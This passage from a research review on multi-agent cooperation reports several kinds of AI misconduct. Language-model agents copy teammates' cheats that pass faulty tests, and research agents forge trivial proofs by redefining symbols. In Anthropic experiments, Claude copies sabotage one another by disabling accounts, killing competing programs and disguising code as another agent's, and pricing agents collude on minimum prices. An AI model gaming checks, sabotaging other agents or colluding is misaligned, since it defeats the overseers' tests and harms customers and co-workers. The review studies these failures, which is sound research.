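The gap between 94% and 4% may overstate the influence of teammates. The cheats in those records came from live agents, and a problem that led one agent to cheat may have led the next to cheat too. A cleaner experiment with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. The 44% was high because agents knew that the check accepted any code that passed the visible tests. In another experiment, that information alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat,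 while 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty record and without that information.

The next table shows how GPT-5.6 Luna responded to different signs of approval and disapproval. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
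| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected almost all of them | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat | 64% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 21% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |

Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. Most agents copied a cheat that the automatic check had labelled as rejected, and more than two thirds still cheated after learning that the cheater had been penalised. The AI reviewer seems to have had a larger effect, since the cheating rate with it was 34%, far below 96%. But that was still 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat after review, even though the reviewer had approved only 1 of the 172 cheats.

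The labels came from an automatic check or a reviewer, so they are not strictly peer approval. The warnings are closer to it, because they came from an honest teammate, who named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. They worked well when the record did not label the cheat. With one cheater in such a record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A single warning had much less effect once the check had accepted the cheat. An honest agent's note in the record, explaining why it had stopped, made almost no difference.

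One explanation is that acceptance works as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning as a reason to copy. Another is that a teammate's cheat in the record showed agents how to pass the faulty test, which honest code always failed. Disapproval can withdraw the permission, but the cheat is still there to copy. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

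Approval from the check did not sway every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat, so a model can follow a rule that its teammates break. However, it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other 2026 work in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

In another version of the experiments, no code carried a label. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

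### Influence within a task

A fine in Cleanup changes an agent's policy by changing its training reward. The models in Vaid's experiments had fixed weights, so the labels and warnings could affect their behaviour only as text they read during the task. Agents that ignored disapproval also faced no consequences. The results therefore show how much disapproval affects behaviour as information, but not how much a penalty would change behaviour through training.

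The influence of seeing an accepted cheat mostly ended once the text showing it was gone. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

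It could last longer if developers trained models on accepted work. The faulty check's label would then become part of the training reward and directly reward cheating. Vaid calls it an open problem whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set causes lasting misbehaviour.

Two reports from outside these experiments suggest why peers may fail to stop one another. Vaid mentions a 2026 study in which some research agents reported a cheat to the others in their group but had no tools to stop it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* appears to describe the same case. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a mathematical conjecture so that the statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. These agents could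 detect the cheating but could not punish it, so they met only one of the two conditions that peer approval requires.

In the other case, OpenAI agents shared ways of cheating on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) reports no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop this. It suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the agents that found the board were the ones least likely to object, and having more of them there would not have made an objection more likely.

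## Whether trained cooperation holds with new partners and in new settings

Most of the experiments described so far measured cooperation among agents that had trained together. These agents can do well without a general tendency to cooperate, because each policy only has to work with its training partners. An agent with a general tendency to cooperate would also reach mutually beneficial outcomes with new partners that behave differently. Both kinds of agent can earn the same training reward as long as their partners stay the same.

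DRIVE agents kept cooperating when researchers rescaled their rewards, and some strategies that language models learned from moral rewards carried over to other matrix games. These tests changed the payoffs rather than the partners, so they do not show whether the agents would cooperate with new partners.

### Private conventions

Agents that train together can settle on a convention that works only within their group. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) includes a game in which two agents that meet earn reward only if they have chosen the same colour. All colours are equally good, so each group settles on one by chance. With three colours, two groups that train separately settle on different ones two thirds of the time. When that happens, agents coordinate perfectly within their own group, but a pair with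 one agent from each group earns nothing.

A division of labour can be a private convention too. Suppose seven agents learn Cleanup together, and two always clean while five always eat. If a tester fills three places in a new group by drawing from these seven policies at random, with repeats allowed, there is a 36% chance that none of the three cleans. If the tester fills all seven places with copies of one policy, the group fails with either type, because eaters soon run out of apples and cleaners never pick any.

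Leibo and colleagues test whether a group depends on specialists by replacing its members with copies of a single agent, which they call universalization. In a game about running chemical reactions, agents trained with one algorithm did well with each other and with strangers, but poorly in groups of identical copies.

According to Du and colleagues' review, agents that meet strangers have to judge whom to trust, return cooperation, resist exploitation and adapt to unfamiliar conventions. The main difficulty is giving them enough variety in training. One approach is to prepare a policy for each of several partner types and have the agent infer a stranger's type from its actions. Weis and colleagues' results also support varied training, since their agents learned to cooperate only when they trained with varied and unidentified partners.

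### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes a later version of the same collection of games, warns that behaviour overfitted in training can be brittle and is unlikely to work in the real world. Melting Pot therefore separates training from testing:

1. Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, in a game. They can use any method and train for as long as they like.
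2. They place some of these agents in the same game with background agents that the focal agents have never met.
3. The agents play without any further training.
4. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

If m focal agents take part and Rᵢ is the return of agent i, the score is

(1/m) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ).

Some tests add a few strangers to a group made up mostly of the agents being tested, to see whether the group keeps cooperating. Others put a few of the tested agents among a majority of strangers, to see whether they can adapt to the strangers' conventions. The agents already know the game in every test, so the tests measure how they handle new partners but not new environments.

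The background agents were also trained with reinforcement learning. Their designers rewarded them for particular events, such as cleaning, and combined the resulting behaviours with simple code. One agent in Cleanup, for example, cleans only if others are cleaning.

A score from a Melting Pot game measures cooperation with strangers only if the researchers used the tests with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates agents only on the original games and gives every agent the sum of all rewards, so its scores measure teamwork among familiar partners.

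### The original results

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms on 21 games and tested them in more than 80 scenarios. They trained one version of each algorithm with each agent's own reward and a prosocial version with a reward that all the agents shared. They left out the prosocial version in zero-sum games, where the shared reward is always zero.

Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In a stag hunt, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms did about as well as selfish agents when playing with their training partners, but scored closer to random play with strangers. The prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training, so they had not learned to protect themselves against defectors. Sharing the reward also made credit assignment harder, and in some games agents apparently became idle.

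In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random play. Agents trained selfishly on the test scenarios were meant to show the highest achievable score, but even they failed because they did not cooperate with one another.

Because the two versions of each algorithm differed in their reward, these comparisons are evidence that the reward caused the difference in behaviour. However, the researchers trained each version only once per game, so the pattern across games is more reliable than any single result.

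### Why constant cooperation can score badly

Suppose an agent plays long repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Half of its partners always defect. The other half either always cooperate or retaliate forever after one defection. The table gives the agent's average reward per round, excluding the first few rounds.

| Agent's policy | Other half retaliate | Other half always cooperate |
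|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate until the partner defects | 2 | 2 |

An agent that always cooperates gets 3 points from each cooperative partner and nothing from each defector. An agent that stops cooperating with defectors does better in both cases.

The last column shows a weakness in Melting Pot's main score, which ignores what happens to the background agents. An agent gets no credit for helping them and no penalty for harming them, so when some partners never retaliate, the agent that exploits them scores highest. Leibo and colleagues measured the background agents' returns separately and found that they were higher on average alongside prosocial agents, so a prosocial agent can be a good partner and still get a low score.

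### A contest won by hand-written rules

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition with more than 600 participants. It used four games: Cleanup, a prisoner's dilemma on a grid, the berry game described earlier, and Territory, in which agents earn reward by claiming walls. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the final ranking used 51 hidden ones. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 scored higher than the best earlier method.

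The winning agents followed hand-written rules, not learned ones. In Cleanup, they first lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the rest went to eat, though the cleaners could switch to eating if the water stayed clean or enough others were cleaning. In Territory, each agent started with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots, and treated any neighbour that did not perform the same sequence as a stranger.

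The designers deliberately built in these signals as private conventions. They worked because a hidden scenario could contain several focal agents, which could recognise one another and work together against the rest. In one Territory scenario, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared the area. In a Cleanup scenario, the background agents would start cleaning once a focal agent did, so the focal agents cleaned to get them started and then spent their own time eating.

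High-scoring teams often left the background agents with low returns, especially when the teams used hand-written rules. The top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that future contests should rank teams game by game, use more varied scenarios and measure welfare in several ways.

Some teams trained their agents with reshaped rewards. In Cleanup, one team rewarded agents for recent cleaning whenever any agent ate an apple. This credits cleaners for the delayed benefit of their work, which a difference reward computed at each step misses. Another team gave its agents 3 points for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and nothing for any other outcome. The team thought the ideal policy was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against strangers, but its agents could not easily tell the two apart from the images they received.

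The ranking does not show how well these rewards worked, because the teams also differed in their algorithms, networks and training partners.

### The same test for language models

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor contest in which agents act and negotiate in text. In one setting, workers decide whether to join a strike, and in another, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. All 25 teams used the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the program around it, which could store memories, do calculations and prepare the model's input.

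The agents' average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline.

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the 14 hidden ones, which suggests overfitting. The low average is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because Gemma 2 is small and sometimes failed to produce relevant text.

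### Groups of Claude agents

Agents can also fail to cooperate with copies of themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents. Most of these experiments resemble the universalization test because every agent in a group runs on the same model.

In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. In the largest groups, 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 code changes and 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups left most of the changes unresolved, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but mostly by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. Assigning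 roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

Coordination was easier when agents did not depend on one another's work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as much computation and could search more of the code. In the parts of the code that both searched, they found a similar number of flaws per unit of computation.

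Identical agents also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one early run of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. The two Q-learners of Bertrand and colleagues benefited from sharing one table because they switched to cooperation together. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards.

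Groups of three to eight agents that set prices for their own profit did cooperate, at their customers' expense, like the pricing programs discussed earlier. Agents that could communicate privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those that couldn't used a public listing to match each other's prices to the penny.

The most serious conflicts arose when agents had incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

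The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Even the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up their assignments. One agent had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own language.

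Another experiment tested whether agents trust a partner that knows something they don't. Groups of four chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent each favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups of other models in 17% to 36%. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right. Trusting everyone more would not solve this, because other tests showed that agents, especially those running on weaker models, also believed partners that lied.

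### Rules that sustain cooperation between strangers

Anthropic points out that people rely on reputations and courts when they deal with one another, and that agents don't yet have equivalents. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested several such arrangements on six language models. The models played four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, under instructions to maximise their own points. The researchers paired every model with every other and compared the plain games with versions that added one of the following:

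- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but players see their new partner's recent record.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, under rules that everyone knows in advance.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

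A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than choosing for oneself. A contract might require each defector to transfer 1.5 points to its partner. Like the binding payments discussed earlier, this makes cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does. In the experiments, the models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

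The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when all players defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
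| Reputation, with records of past partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Cooperation fell by about half or more when partners changed every round, even though players could see each other's records. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. A good record therefore did not bring an agent more cooperation, although in theory good records can sustain cooperation between strangers as repetition does between regular partners. Giving the models more information about past partners slightly reduced cooperation.

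Mediation and contracts require less trust in a stranger, because the mediator or the payment protects a player whose partner defects. But an outside party must enforce them, and players must understand the proposals. GPT-4o often failed to delegate and scored only 0.24 with mediation. Defection by every player also remains a possible equilibrium under all these arrangements.

Without any arrangement, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated, and it averaged −0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. The newer models nearly always defected, even Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off, so a model can defect without reasoning before it answers. Reasoning training could still be a cause, because Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all modern models on written reasoning from earlier ones. The instruction to maximise points may also have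 contributed.

### Which results can be traced to the reward

To show that a training reward caused a behaviour, researchers have to train agents with different rewards and keep everything else the same. Only one of the main studies in this section did so.

| Study | What differed between the agents or groups | Did the training reward vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Own or shared reward, for each of three algorithms | Yes, in controlled comparisons |
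| Trivedi and colleagues | Rewards, algorithms, training partners and hand-written rules | Yes, but together with much else |
| Smith and colleagues | The program around one fixed model | No |
| Anthropic | Models, instructions and group size | No |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Models and the rules of the game | No |

Comparisons between finished models, such as those of the reasoning models discussed earlier, can't fill this gap. The selection in *CoopEval* doesn't fill it either, because it changed how common each model was without training any of them. A contract changes a player's payoffs, but the model responds to it as text in its instructions, and its weights don't change.

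The research organisation METR has documented agents giving up their own chance of success for a group. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) lists rewards for shared objectives as only one of three possible explanations. The other two are a trained tendency to agree and examples of self-sacrifice in human writing.

Of the experiments on language models, those by Piche and colleagues come closest to a controlled test with new partners, because they paired copies of one model that had been trained in different ways. Greedy partners could exploit the copies trained on summed rewards, just as they could exploit the prosocial agents in Melting Pot.
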